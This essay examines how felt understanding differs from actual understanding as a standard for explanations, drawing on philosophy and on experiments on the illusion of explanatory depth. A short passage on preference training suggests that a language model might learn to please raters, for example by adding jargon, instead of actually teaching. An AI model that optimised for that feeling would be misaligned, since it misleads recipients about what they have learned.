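# Felt understanding and actual understanding as standards for good explanations

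## What understanding is and what the feeling of it is

An explanation answers a question about why something happened or how something works. An explainer, who may be a person or an AI system, gives it to a recipient. The quickest way to find out whether it worked is to ask the recipient, who mostly reports a feeling, such as that it was clear or that it clicked. Philosophers and psychologists distinguish this feeling, called felt understanding, from actual understanding, which is what the recipient can now do with the subject. The two often occur together, but when they don't, people's ratings of an explanation are a poor measure of their actual understanding.

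For much of the twentieth century, philosophers of science mentioned understanding mainly to set it aside. Carl Hempel, whose account of explanation dominated the field until the 1970s, held that a good explanation is a valid argument from laws of nature and particular circumstances to the event in question. He left the question of whether anyone feels enlightened by the argument to psychology. Michael Scriven objected in 1962 that understanding, like knowledge, is not a private feeling, since teachers test both in examinations. *Focusing on Scientific Understanding* (de Regt, Leonelli and Eigner 2009) traces the dispute from there. Most philosophers who write about understanding now agree with Scriven at least that understanding and the feeling of it are different things.

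### Truth, understanding, feeling, rating

The explanation that a toilet tank stops filling because a float rises with the water and shuts a valve is true if the toilet works that way, whether or not anyone hears it. Whether it produces understanding depends on the listener. It may be all an adult needs but not help a child who has never heard of a valve. De Regt and his co-editors describe this as a difference in the number of terms, since explanation involves a theory and a phenomenon, while understanding also requires a person.

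An explanation can give a listener the feeling of having understood, which is separate from understanding. A rating is further removed from understanding than that feeling is. It is any report by a recipient on an explanation's quality, either a score or a choice between two explanations. Someone who felt lost may give full marks because the explainer was patient, and someone who followed every word may take marks off for length.

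The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) points out that a mistaken explanation can give people a strong sense of insight, as it does for conspiracy theorists, while an accurate one can give them none. Actual understanding is more closely tied to truth than the feeling is. According to Newman (2012), in *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, Isaac Newton understood ballistics because his mechanics, though strictly false, is close to the truth, but Joseph Priestley did not understand burning, which he explained by a nonexistent substance called phlogiston.

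Ratings also depend on which question people are asked. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo asked people how satisfying they found an explanation and, separately, how comprehensible it was, meaning how well people say they could follow it. When the experimenters replaced plain words with technical ones in circular explanations, which only restate the thing to be explained, satisfaction rose by 0.40 points on average and comprehensibility fell by 0.48. If a form asks only "how good was this?", each rater has to decide which of the two questions to answer.

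### What a person who understands can do

In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, the philosopher of science Ylikoski (2009) defines understanding as an ability that rests on knowing what depends on what. A person who understands something can say what would happen if something were different. Ylikoski says people can show their understanding by controlling or repairing the thing, predicting its behaviour, and explaining it to others. The toilet tank illustrates what each of these takes.

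In the common North American toilet design, a rubber flapper covers the outlet at the bottom of the tank. Pressing the handle pulls a chain that lifts the flapper. The flapper is buoyant, so it stays up while the tank empties into the bowl and settles back over the outlet when the water has gone. The rush of water fills a bent pipe behind the bowl and starts a siphon, which pulls the bowl's contents down the drain. As the water in the tank drops, a float sinks with it and opens the fill valve. Fresh water then raises the float, which shuts the valve at a set height. An open overflow tube in the tank carries any excess water into the bowl.

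Re-explaining this means more than repeating it. A useful check is to ask why one step leads to the next, such as why the tank goes on emptying after you let go of the handle. The answer is that the flapper floats. A person who has connected the parts can work this out, but someone who has only memorised the sentence "the handle lifts the flapper" can't. Newman makes the same point about a novice who memorises the law of refraction and the conditions for a rainbow. The novice no more understands the rainbow than someone who has memorised one grandmaster's game understands how to win at chess.

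**Predicting a changed case** requires the recipient to work out something the explanation didn't cover. Suppose somebody turns off a toilet's water supply at the wall. The toilet will flush once more, because the tank is already full. After that the handle does nothing, but a bucket of water, which the explanation didn't mention, will still flush the toilet if it is tipped quickly into the bowl. If it is tipped slowly, the water only trickles away over the bend, because it never fills the pipe and the siphon never starts.

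**Diagnosing a fault** means working backwards from a symptom. Say the toilet trickles all day. The City of Portland's *How to find and fix a toilet leak* recommends putting food colouring in the tank and waiting at least 15 minutes without flushing; colour in the bowl means a leak. The City of Kirkland's *Water Bill* page adds a rule: colour in the bowl means that the flapper leaks and needs replacing. Usually that will be right. But if the float sits too high, or the fill valve fails to close, water spills into the overflow tube, and the overflow tube also leads to the bowl. Coloured water can arrive by that route with a perfectly good flapper in place. A householder who has learned the rule buys a new flapper and still has the trickle. One who understands the tank lifts the lid first and looks at whether water is running into the tube. (Kirkland's page describes the overflow fault too,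 and how to spot it, but the reader has to put the two paragraphs together.)

A person can have some of these abilities without the others. A handyman may be able to fix any toilet on the street without being able to say why the fix works. Ylikoski counts this as tacit understanding, which is enough for the repair but not for science. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) recount in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* that someone asked Newton in the 1690s which of three dice outcomes was the most probable. He calculated the correct answer, but the verbal reason he gave for it would have led to wrong answers on slightly different versions of the problem. One right answer is therefore weak evidence of understanding. By Ylikoski's rough measure, a person's understanding is deeper the more kinds of failure they can repair and the more varied the questions they can answer.

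Newman thinks that definitions of this sort can be too demanding. He imagines someone who knows the principle that keeps an aeroplane up and can see that the conclusion follows from it, but is hopeless at derivations. Surely, Newman says, this person understands why the plane stays up. This is a fair argument against testing people with calculations, but a much weaker one against questions like the one about the bucket. The person in Newman's example should be able to say what happens to the plane if the upward force drops below its weight. If they can't, it is hard to see how they differ from the novice with the rainbow. Newman's deeper objection is that we can use abilities to recognise understanding but not to explain what it consists of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers also disagree about whether the abilities involved are specially different from those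 behind ordinary knowledge. Someone judging explanations can leave both questions open, because they only need to recognise understanding.

### The feeling, and the four combinations

The feeling of understanding is useful because it gives people the confidence to try something and signals when to stop looking for more information. Ylikoski, following the psychologist Frank Keil, thinks such a signal is worth having even if it is sometimes wrong, because completely understanding anything would take impractically long. But the feeling is a poor measure of how much someone understands. It tends to come all at once ("now I get it!"), whereas understanding comes in degrees, and it doesn't directly show what the person knows. According to the philosopher J. D. Trout, scientists and laypeople nonetheless use it as a cue to whether an explanation is correct.

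*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes how people can confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts make it work. Everybody can flush a toilet, for example, and that familiarity may be part of why people overestimate how well they could explain such devices. Psychologists call this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth.

Felt and actual understanding can combine in four ways.

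| | Feels that they understand | Does not feel that they understand |
|---|---|---|
| **Does understand** | A plumber traces the trickle to a high float and is sure of the reason. | A trainee predicts what the bucket will do and finds the fault, but says "I never really got this." |
| **Does not understand** | A householder has flushed the toilet for twenty years, is sure how it works, and cannot say why the tank stops filling. | A visitor lifts the lid for the first time and admits to having no idea. |

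People often forget that someone can understand a thing without feeling that they do, or can underestimate how well they understand it. Ylikoski explicitly allows for both. There is some evidence that people err in this direction. When Cruz and Lombrozo had people write explanations and guess how good another person would think them, the guesses were on average too low. Because the guesses were compared with other people's opinions and not with a test, the finding doesn't show that the writers understood more than they thought. It shows only that people's confidence in their explanations can be too low as well as too high.

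The plumber and the visitor report their understanding accurately, so an explainer could safely learn from their ratings. The householder stops asking too early. The trainee keeps asking for explanations he or she no longer needs, or pays somebody else to do the repair. If each of them had just heard an explanation of the tank, the householder would give top marks to one that failed, and the trainee would complain about one that worked.

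### Calibration

Calibration is the match between how much people think they understand and how much they actually understand. There are at least two ways to measure it, and they can give different results. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe hear an explanation of the toilet tank and another of a door lock. After each one, they guess how many of ten test questions they will get right, and then they take the test.

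| | Tank: guess | Tank: score | Lock: guess | Lock: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Ben | 7 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Chloe | 5 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

On the tank, all three guess three points too high, so their guesses are badly calibrated in level. But because they are all off by the same amount, their guesses still rank them correctly, and the correlation between guess and score (a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of figures rise and fall together) is 1. On the lock, the guesses are accurate on average, since the average guess and the average score are both 6. But Ana, the most confident, does worst and Chloe, the least confident, does best, and the correlation is −1.

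Whether the level or the order of the ratings matters depends on the decision. Ana, who is deciding whether to take her own toilet apart, needs the level to be right. A teacher who wants to know which of the three needs help needs only the order, so a constant error of three points does no harm. Ratings that are all too high can also be used to compare explanations, as long as the better explanation still gets the higher rating. Cruz and Lombrozo measured calibration by correlation, so some groups of their writers could guess too low on average and still count as calibrated. They compared people's guesses with other people's ratings. Calibration against a test of what people can do is a stricter standard, and good calibration by one standard does not guarantee good calibration by the other.

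### Two views of satisfaction

On the evidential view, satisfaction matters only as a sign of understanding. If an explanation satisfies people but doesn't enable them to do anything new, then on this view their satisfaction doesn't make it a better explanation.

On the constitutive view, satisfaction is part of what makes at least some explanations good. If two such explanations teach the same amount, the more satisfying one is better for that reason alone.

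### Training on people's choices

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. After training one on a very large body of writing, developers commonly train it further on human choices. The model produces two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. In the classic version, developers use many of these picks to train another program, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. This is called preference training, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A pick between two explanations is a rating, and people generally make it straight after reading, before they have tried to predict or repair anything. The training should yield better teaching when felt and actual understanding go together, but when they differ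 it favours whatever produced the feeling, and a novice's pick counts as much as an expert's. Cruz and Lombrozo suggest that if jargon makes poor explanations more satisfying, models might come to include it by default, and readers would be unlikely to notice that anything was wrong. They did not test this on a model.

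## Deciding whether satisfaction is the goal or only a sign of it

Anyone who scores explanations needs to know what the explanations are for. If satisfying the recipient is the goal, or part of it, a satisfaction rating measures that directly. If satisfaction is only a sign of understanding, the rating is indirect evidence, and a good test of understanding should take precedence when the two disagree.

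### Three claims about satisfaction

People who say that satisfaction matters may mean that it is sufficient, so that any explanation that satisfies its recipient is good. They may mean that it is necessary, so that no explanation is good unless it satisfies its recipient. Or they may mean that it is a further good alongside understanding, which adds to an explanation's value but is neither necessary nor sufficient for the explanation to be good. The evidential view rejects all three claims. Anyone who holds the constitutive view has to say which they accept, and for which explanations.

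Satisfaction is not sufficient for a good explanation, because a conspiracy theory can delight its readers and teach them nothing true. It is not necessary either, provided we agree that the trainee who can find the fault in a toilet but says "I never really got this" was given a good explanation. Neither case counts against the claim that satisfaction is a good in addition to actual understanding. That claim is hard to refute, but it is incomplete until somebody says how much satisfaction is worth.

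Suppose people who hear explanation A answer eight of ten test questions correctly and rate it 5 out of 10 for satisfaction, while people who hear explanation B answer six correctly and rate it 9. If satisfaction only breaks ties, A is better. If each point of satisfaction is worth *w* test questions, A scores 8 + 5*w* and B scores 6 + 9*w*, so B is better when *w* is more than one half. Anyone who adds a satisfaction score to a test score has chosen a value for *w*, perhaps without realizing it.

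### Hempel and the flagpole

Hempel came closest to rejecting all three claims, at least for science. De Regt and colleagues trace his position to a 1948 paper with Paul Oppenheim, which distinguished psychological understanding, a feeling of "empathic familiarity" with the thing explained, from theoretical understanding, which means showing that the thing is a special case of a general regularity. Hempel and Oppenheim held that a scientific explanation has to provide only theoretical understanding, and that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient. In 1965 Hempel added that an explanation helps us understand an event by showing that, given the laws and the circumstances, we should have expected it.

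The standard objection to Hempel uses a flagpole. Light travels in straight lines, the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, and the pole's shadow on level ground is ten metres long, so the pole is ten metres high. This valid argument from a law and true particulars shows that we should have expected that height, but nobody thinks the pole is ten metres high *because* its shadow is ten metres long. In a similar example, a man faithfully takes birth control pills and does not get pregnant. In *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal*, Grimm (2005) points out that philosophers count such cases against Hempel because the arguments produce no understanding. He concludes that we judge explanations by the understanding they produce, and so need an account of understanding first.

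We can check, without consulting any feeling, that the flagpole argument produces no understanding. If somebody saws two metres off the pole, the shadow shrinks to eight metres. If we wait until evening, the shadow grows and the pole doesn't. The argument goes from effect to cause, which Hempel's definition allows. A defender of Hempel can repair the definition by requiring explanations to cite causes, and still leave the feeling to psychology, so we have no reason yet to make satisfaction a standard for explanations.

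Hempel's approach is less helpful to a teacher who must choose between two valid explanations for a class. The philosopher Michael Friedman objected in 1974 that a theory of explanation should show what kind of understanding explanations provide and how they provide it. But he agreed with Hempel that what counts as an explanation must not depend on what seems natural to a particular person or in a particular period.

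### Gopnik's drive for causal knowledge

*Explanation as Orgasm and the Drive for Causal Knowledge* (Gopnik, 2000), a revision of a 1998 paper, offers a reason why people want the feeling of understanding so much, even if it matters little to whether something is explained. Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, argues that the feeling is the reward in a biological drive. Humans, and young children above all, build causal maps, which are mental representations of what causes what. She compares these to a rat's map of a maze, which lets the rat find the food from a new starting place, where a rat that had only learned "left, then right" would be lost. A causal map similarly lets people predict and do things they have never tried. Building one takes a lot of exploration, and most of the benefit comes much later, so Gopnik proposes that evolution made the work rewarding in the meantime. People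 feel an unsettling "hmm" when something doesn't fit their map and a pleasant "aha" when it does. She compares the role of the "aha" in forming theories to the role of orgasm in reproduction.

Gopnik's evidence is better for the maps than for the reward. In one experiment, three-year-olds watched some objects set off a machine that lit up and played music. They later grouped the objects by whether they had set it off, even when the objects looked different. They did not do this when the experimenter merely held an object over the machine and pressed a button to start it. So the children were tracking causes, but the experiment did not measure how they felt. Her evidence for the feeling is what she has seen of children's faces in her experiments, and she gives no counts. She reports that children who are between two theories frown and purse their lips, while children who have just formed a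 new one often look delighted by problems it applies to.

Gopnik accepts that people can have the "aha" without gaining knowledge. Some mystics feel that everything suddenly makes sense but can't say what they have learned, and something similar seems to happen in certain kinds of paranoia. Knowledge can also come without the feeling, as when scientists in many places reach a correct answer together and none of them experiences the moment of discovery. She also allows that people can really form a theory and enjoy it even though the theory is false, and suggests that magical and mythical explanations may be of this kind.

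A serious objection to relying on the feeling is that the drive has to produce accurate maps only on average, over a whole childhood of handling things. A toddler with the wrong idea about what makes a toy fall soon finds out, but an adult reading an explanation can have the "aha" without ever handling the thing explained. An explainer can also learn to supply the "aha" directly. Contraception shows how thoroughly people can separate a reward from the function it evolved to serve.

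Gopnik replies with a comparison to eyesight. Visual illusions don't show that vision is generally unreliable, and the number of people over forty who wear glasses doesn't show that eyes are useless. She suggests that science corrects our theory-forming abilities as an optometrist corrects our sight. This is a good defence of having the drive, but it gives little support to any particular rating, which may rest on a sense of understanding that hasn't been corrected.

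On Gopnik's view, satisfaction is valuable as a means, and its value depends on what people do next. A false explanation that produces the "aha" does more harm than one that leaves the recipient puzzled, because a puzzled recipient will ask again. A teacher who agrees with Gopnik has reason to want pupils to enjoy working things out, but no reason to be pleased when a bad explanation satisfies them.

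### Whether people can tell that they understand

Ratings would be much safer if people who understood something always knew that they did. The philosopher Zagzebski (2001), in *Recovering Understanding*, holds that they do. She describes understanding as comprehending a structure, such as a car, a piece of music or a person's character, and thinks we see how its parts fit together much as we see a diagram. Because we see these connections, she considers understanding transparent, so that "it is impossible to understand without understanding that one understands". That would make felt understanding necessary for actual understanding, and the trainee who finds the fault but denies understanding the tank could not exist. Zagzebski also thinks people can trust an apparent state of understanding more than almost any other state of mind, which comes close to making the feeling sufficient as well.

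Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, gives the example of a broken refrigerator. You open the door and find the light off and the inside warm. Then you notice that the cord is unplugged, and you think you understand why the refrigerator stopped. But perhaps a short circuit stopped it, and someone unplugged it afterwards for fear of fire. The two situations would seem exactly the same to you, so even when the unplugged cord is the cause, you can't tell by reflection that you have understood. Grimm points out that reflection can't establish even the more modest claim that refrigerators need electricity, because that is also a claim about the world.

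Zagzebski replies that understanding belongs to practices, which give people ways to find and correct their mistakes. Someone who repairs refrigerators, for example, would push the plug back in and see whether the light came on. Grimm objects that astrology is a practice too, and that it may feel just as orderly to an astrologer as physics does to a physicist. He seems to be right about the feeling. Zagzebski is right that some practices catch errors, but the repairer catches this one by noticing that the refrigerator stays warm, not by reflecting on how well he or she understands it.

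The refrigerator example shows that the feeling of understanding is not sufficient for understanding. To consider whether it is necessary, Grimm (2015) turns to infants in *Understanding and Transparency*. In experiments by the psychologist Susan Carey and her colleagues, infants of seven to ten months saw a beanbag fly out from behind a screen. When the screen was removed, they looked noticeably longer if nobody was there than if somebody was. Grimm takes this to mean that they had grasped that beanbags don't throw themselves, although they could not reflect on the thought, let alone rate it. This is fairly weak evidence, since Gopnik warns that long looks may come from an automatic preference of the visual system and not from any theory. A better example is a toddler who has brought down a toy by pushing its stand and pushes the stand again next time, because the child is using the toy's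 dependence on the stand to bring it down.

A defender of transparency could call this a lower, animal kind of understanding and say that the reflective, adult kind is still transparent. Grimm accepts the distinction but thinks that using it this way concedes the point, because the transparency then comes from reflection and not from understanding. In the earlier paper, he concedes that our understanding of concepts may be transparent, but understanding why a machine or a disease behaves as it does is not. The feeling of understanding could still be a fairly reliable sign of understanding without guaranteeing it, and Grimm disagrees with Trout and de Regt about whether it is.

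### Experiencing what one already knows

The philosopher Bourget (2015) gives consciousness a more modest role in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*. He starts by distinguishing believing something from grasping it. At school he learned that the Sun has about 1,300,000 times the volume of the Earth. He believed it easily, but he grasped it better when he pictured a basketball beside an apple seed. On his theory, to grasp something at a given moment is to have a conscious experience with that thing as its content.

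The main rival is the view that grasping is an ability to draw inferences, which is close to the definition of actual understanding as what a person can do. Bourget gives several arguments against it. One is that if how well you grasp a claim were the share of its consequences you can infer, everyone's grasp of every claim would be zero, because every claim has infinitely many consequences and a brain can draw only finitely many inferences. Another is that people can draw the inferences without having the grasp. For example, someone can calculate correctly with the Sun's volume in cubic kilometres and have no real sense of how big it is.

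The mathematical argument needn't worry anyone who tests understanding, because a test uses a finite list of questions that matter for some purpose, so a score of eight out of ten makes sense. The point about the Sun is harder to dismiss, because it suggests that someone could answer every question on the list and still lack something. Bourget's answer is that what they lack shows in how they act. He imagines Jane, who smoked for over fifteen years while knowing all the dangers, and who quit when a colleague was found to have lung cancer. Fear or sadness might have made her quit instead. Bourget admits that emotion can do this without any change in grasp, but he stipulates that Jane quit because her grasp improved. Since he invented her, her case isn't evidence about real smokers. His example of charity appeals is better. Pictures of a few people in need move donors more than statistics about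 millions, and sympathy can't be the whole explanation, because we still need to know why the pictures produce sympathy and the statistics don't.

Critics have objected that feeling one understands and actually understanding don't always occur together. Bourget replies that his theory is about a different experience. On his account, grasping the size of the Sun means experiencing *that size*, or something near it, rather than experiencing oneself as having understood. So even if he is right that consciousness is necessary for grasping, it doesn't follow that satisfaction is. Grasping also isn't enough for a good explanation, since people can grasp things that are false.

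The paper *Why Mary left her room* accepts Bourget's arguments and treats grasping and knowing as two separate aims of inquiry. Its title refers to a thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour but has never seen any. If grasping is a separate aim, an explanation that makes a danger vivid is better in one respect than a dry one that teaches the same facts, and for an anti-smoking campaign that respect may matter most. But satisfaction ratings are a poor measure of this benefit, because a vivid account of lung cancer may leave a smoker more disturbed than satisfied.

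### Explanations that need the recipient's agreement

Ludwig Wittgenstein went furthest towards making the recipient the judge, though only for some explanations. In lectures on aesthetics at Cambridge in 1938, which survive in his students' notes, he gave the example of someone who looks at a door and feels that something is wrong with it. Another person suggests that it is too low, and the first says, "Yes, that's it." In such cases, he said, the explanation to give is the one that the person accepts. This is a little like helping somebody find a word on the tip of their tongue, where nobody else can say that they have accepted the wrong one. Wittgenstein denied that "too low" is a hypothesis about what causes the discomfort, of the kind a psychologist would test on many people.

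If agreement alone makes an explanation right, it is hard to say what is wrong with agreement obtained by charm or authority. Wittgenstein thought people accepted Sigmund Freud's interpretations of dreams partly for their charm. He described the result as persuasion, where Freud had claimed discovery. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum made a related objection to psychoanalysis in 1984, arguing that a patient's agreement is poor evidence for an interpretation when the analyst may have suggested it.

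A defender of Wittgenstein can reply that agreement is more than a passing feeling. Wittgenstein warned that saying an explanation "clicks" is a simile, because nothing actually clicks. Somebody who sincerely accepts that the door is too low will expect a higher one to look right. If the builder raises it and the discomfort remains, they will probably say that the height wasn't the problem. This reply is reasonable, but anyone who makes it concedes that a later experience can show an earlier agreement to be mistaken. Agreement is also different from satisfaction, since a person can accept an explanation as exactly right and still be disappointed by it.

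### A withdrawal test

The goal can differ between explanations, and the recipient can help settle what it is in a particular case. If they would withdraw their rating on learning that the explanation was false, or after failing a test on what it was supposed to teach, they meant the rating as a report of understanding. Gopnik gives the example of a solution that seems brilliant in the middle of the night but turns out not to work when one deciphers the notes in the morning. Hardly anyone would still call it a good solution because of how it felt at the time.

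It matters whether the rating is "I could follow it" or "now I know why". Bourget observes that you wouldn't have to withdraw your claim to grasp Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, if you learned that it was false. In the same way, a recipient who learns that an explanation is false can still say they could follow it, but can no longer say they know why.

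Some people will refuse to withdraw a rating, perhaps because they value the satisfaction for its own sake, or perhaps just because they dislike admitting a mistake. The next step is to ask whether they would accept the same satisfaction without the understanding, for instance from a pill that produced the "aha" and taught them nothing. Anyone who would be just as happy with the pill wasn't looking for an explanation. Refusing the pill doesn't prove that satisfaction is worthless, because it may still be worth having in addition to understanding. A choice between two explanations that teach the same amount, one more satisfying than the other, would test this.

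Finally, it matters who else relies on the result. A recipient who is content to be wrong may be entitled to that, but not on behalf of other people. Since answers about imaginary cases are easy to give, it is better to use a real test where possible and see whether the recipient's rating changes. People's ratings of their own understanding often change after they try to explain something.

An old stone arch bridge stays up because every stone in the arch presses on the ones beside it, and together they push down and outwards on the supports at either end, called abutments. The arch can stand only as long as the abutments hold. Suppose a town councillor asks how the arch stays up, and a guide says that the keystone at the top holds all the other stones in place. This answer is satisfying, and the stone's name seems to confirm it, but the keystone is a wedge like its neighbours, and builders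 usually put it in last.

Suppose a contractor wants to dig a deep trench beside one abutment. Somebody who believes the keystone explanation has no reason to worry, but somebody who understands the arch knows that if the abutment slides outwards, the arch will spread and crack, and may fall. A councillor who approved the trench and then learned this would surely withdraw the rating, and would not want the pill. Even if the councillor still liked the keystone story, that preference would not represent anyone else who crosses the bridge. Here satisfaction is only a sign of understanding, and a weak one, since the wrong explanation produced plenty of it. If two explanations both correctly predict the trench's effect, the council may as well choose the more enjoyable one.

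**Why a musical phrase sounds finished.** In "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", the tune sounds as if it must go on after "star" but could stop after "what you are". A music teacher explains that "star" falls on the fifth note of the scale, while the next line moves down step by step to the home note. The pupil hums both lines and agrees. Wittgenstein's view fits this case fairly well, because if the pupil had still heard both endings as equally finished, the teacher would not have explained how she hears the tune, even if a textbook supported the explanation.

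Still, her agreement can be premature. If the tune is in C major, the teacher can play the last note, C, over an A minor chord instead of C major. The melody is the same, and C belongs to both chords, but the ending now sounds unsettled to listeners used to Western harmony. The pupil will probably withdraw part of what she accepted and say that the chord matters as well as the note. She does so because of what she hears, not because an expert has overruled her.

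Suppose, though, that the teacher had only told her that the line was like someone coming downstairs to their own front door. She has nothing to withdraw, because she never took that as a statement of fact. If the comparison makes her enjoy the song more, that counts in its favour, and nobody else is relying on it. Enjoyment is no longer enough if she starts writing accompaniments for a choir, because she then has to predict which chords will make an ending sound final.

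A man in therapy comes to believe that he never asks for help because his father used to mock him for it, and the thought brings him great relief. He is making one claim about what happened and another about what it caused, and he is also describing the shame he feels now. His sister then tells him that their father was working abroad in those years and that an uncle did the mocking. He ought to withdraw the part about his father, but he can keep the part about his shame, on which he is the best authority, though he could still be wrong.

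He might answer that it doesn't matter, because the story helps him. In 1982 the psychoanalyst Donald Spence called this kind of value narrative truth, which lies in a story's coherence and its power to help the patient, and distinguished it from historical truth. Unlike the councillor, the patient may also reasonably accept the pill, since he came to therapy to feel better. Relief is therefore a goal of the therapy, but it doesn't make the account of his childhood correct. The causal claim also matters for his treatment. If fear of mockery stops him from asking for help, he should find it easier to ask in an anonymous letter than face to face, and he and his therapist can find out whether he does. If he doesn't, a treatment designed around that fear may be the wrong one.

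Others besides the two of them may rely on his account. His father has a stake in it once the man repeats the accusation to the rest of the family, and how much relief the story brought has no bearing on whether his father did it.

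## Checking people's ratings of their own understanding

You can check a person's rating of their own understanding by asking them to explain the thing and then rate themselves again. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil did this in 2002, mostly with household devices. People's ratings usually fell after they tried to explain, and Rozenblit and Keil concluded that people had overrated their understanding at first, an error they called the illusion of explanatory depth. Other researchers have found the same fall many times since, but they disagree about the cause.

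### The procedure

Rozenblit and Keil's experiment needs only paper and a patient volunteer. Leaving out one step of their own, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, followed it like this:

1. People learn to use a 7-point scale of understanding from worked examples. One example is a crossbow, with sample explanations that deserve a 1, a 4 and a 7.
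2. They rate how well they understand each item on a list. Rozenblit and Keil's list had 48 items, including a zipper and a can opener.
3. They write out how a few of the items work (four, in the original) and rate those items again. The instructions tell them to "state precisely how each step causes the next step".
4. They answer a diagnostic question about each of those items and rate it again. The question is one that nobody can answer without knowing the mechanism, such as how pulling the handle of an air pump makes air enter the chamber.
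5. They read an expert's short explanation and, in the light of it, rate how well they understood the item before reading.
6. They rate how well they understand the item now.

The last two ratings separate what people already knew from what the expert has just taught them. Most later experiments stop after step 3 and compare only the first two ratings.

People's ratings of their own understanding usually fall moderately after they try to explain something. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) cites an estimate of 0.49 standard deviations from two of the original studies, or about half the typical spread of ratings. In *Perceptions of Explanation Completeness Help Decrease Knowledge Overestimation* (Wilson and Marsh, 2023), about fifty students explained five devices, and their average rating fell from 4.23 to 3.54. Individuals varied a great deal. After explaining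 the zipper, 65% of the students lowered their rating and 16% raised it. For the flush toilet, 39% lowered it and 31% raised it, and the average fall was too small to distinguish from chance.

Rozenblit and Keil also found that ratings did not fall for procedures, such as cooking pasta, and fell much less for facts, such as national capitals, and for the plots of films. They took this to mean that the illusion is more than ordinary overconfidence, which should inflate all these ratings alike. But the illusion may be less specific to causal knowledge than these results suggested. In Meyers's 2024 doctoral thesis, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, ratings did fall for familiar film plots, though again not for common procedures. Candice Mills and Keil reported in 2004 that children have the illusion too.

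### Why the first rating is too high

Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people mistake the parts they can see for parts they understand. In their data, people's initial ratings of their own understanding were higher for devices with a larger share of visible parts. But such devices also tend to have fewer parts, so they may really be easier to understand.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes an experiment that avoids this problem. In it, 329 students rated their understanding of the same 41 devices, but half saw a picture of each device whole and half saw it opened up or taken apart. The average rating was 5.37 for whole devices and 4.22 for exposed ones, and every device except the spray bottle was rated higher when shown whole. Seeing the parts lowered people's ratings, the opposite of what the visible-parts idea predicts. In a second experiment, without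 pictures, students who had just answered true-or-false questions about mechanisms rated their understanding lower than students who had answered questions about what devices are for. This suggests that the first result was not just due to pictures of exposed parts looking daunting.

These results better fit Rozenblit and Keil's other suggestion, that people confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how it does it. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz think the wording of the first question causes much of the illusion. They gave some of their 83 students the original instructions and told the others to rate their knowledge of the physical and mechanical workings. Ratings fell by 0.60 standard deviations less with the new instructions. The fall disappeared for the air pump and shrank for the zipper. On this account, many people correctly answer the first question as they understand it, then discover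 that the experimenter was asking something else.

Confusing what something does with how it works can't fully explain the illusion of understanding, because Rozenblit and Keil also found the illusion for earthquakes and tides, which have no function to confuse with a mechanism. The illusion was perhaps a little smaller there than for devices. Rozenblit and Keil considered the confusion a small factor. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's results suggest it is a larger one, but those results come from only two devices. The size of the factor hardly matters to someone collecting ratings, because a person who reads "understand" as "know how to use" will give a misleading answer either way.

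People's ratings may also reflect what they think they ought to know. In earlier work, Gaviria and Corredor found a larger illusion of understanding for historical topics that people thought it desirable to be able to explain. In 2024 they tested whether this effect was quick and unreflective. They had 262 students rate their understanding of events in their national history, some under time pressure and while holding patterns of dots and strings of syllables in memory. Neither the desirability of the topic nor the extra load had a direct effect on the illusion. In an unplanned analysis, students who did worse on the memory tasks overrated their understanding more. This result appeared only after the main predictions had failed, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment before anyone relies on it.

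Other people's knowledge can inflate ratings too. People rated their own understanding of invented natural phenomena higher when Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told them that scientists understood the phenomena and that the explanation was easy to obtain. Shiffrin and colleagues expect such illusions to grow as search engines and AI systems make answers easier to obtain.

*Fulfilling Curiosity with AI* (Aslanov and Felmer, 2025) reports an experiment that gives this worry some support. The experiment gave 102 students four questions, such as how zippers work. One group asked a version of ChatGPT that returned prepared explanations. Another group read the same explanations on a screen without knowing where they came from, and the rest read nothing. All the students rated how good an explanation they could give, wrote one, and then rated what they had written. Ratings fell most in the ChatGPT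 group, by about half a point more than among those who had read the identical text. The ChatGPT group also wrote shorter explanations than the readers did. Shorter explanations aren't necessarily worse, and the abstract gives no scores for quality, so the students may have lost confidence without having learned less. The differences between the two groups probably came from asking for the explanations or knowing their source, since the text was the same.

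### Explaining a zipper and doubting the helicopter

Trying to explain one device can lower people's ratings of how well they understand others. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) asked 240 people to rate their understanding of six devices, explain one of them, and rate all six again. The average rating fell from 3.99 to 3.60 for the device they had explained and from 3.99 to 3.45 for the five they had not. The usual account of why ratings fall is that people who try to explain a zipper, for example, discover a gap in their knowledge of zippers and correct their estimate. On that account, ratings of the other five devices should not have changed.

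In two further experiments, a control group typed a paragraph describing a bedroom instead of explaining anything. The first experiment used only devices. The second also included natural phenomena and economic questions, such as how snow forms and how trade with China affects the average American. This time, everyone read before both ratings that "understanding" meant being able to give a step-by-step causal explanation.

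| | First rating | Second rating | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Devices only** | | | |
| The item people explained | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| The items they did not explain | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| All items, after copying a text | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |
| **Mixed topics** | | | |
| The item people explained | 4.07 | 3.86 | 0.21 |
| The items they did not explain | 4.01 | 3.59 | 0.42 |
| All items, after copying a text | 4.10 | 3.95 | 0.15 |

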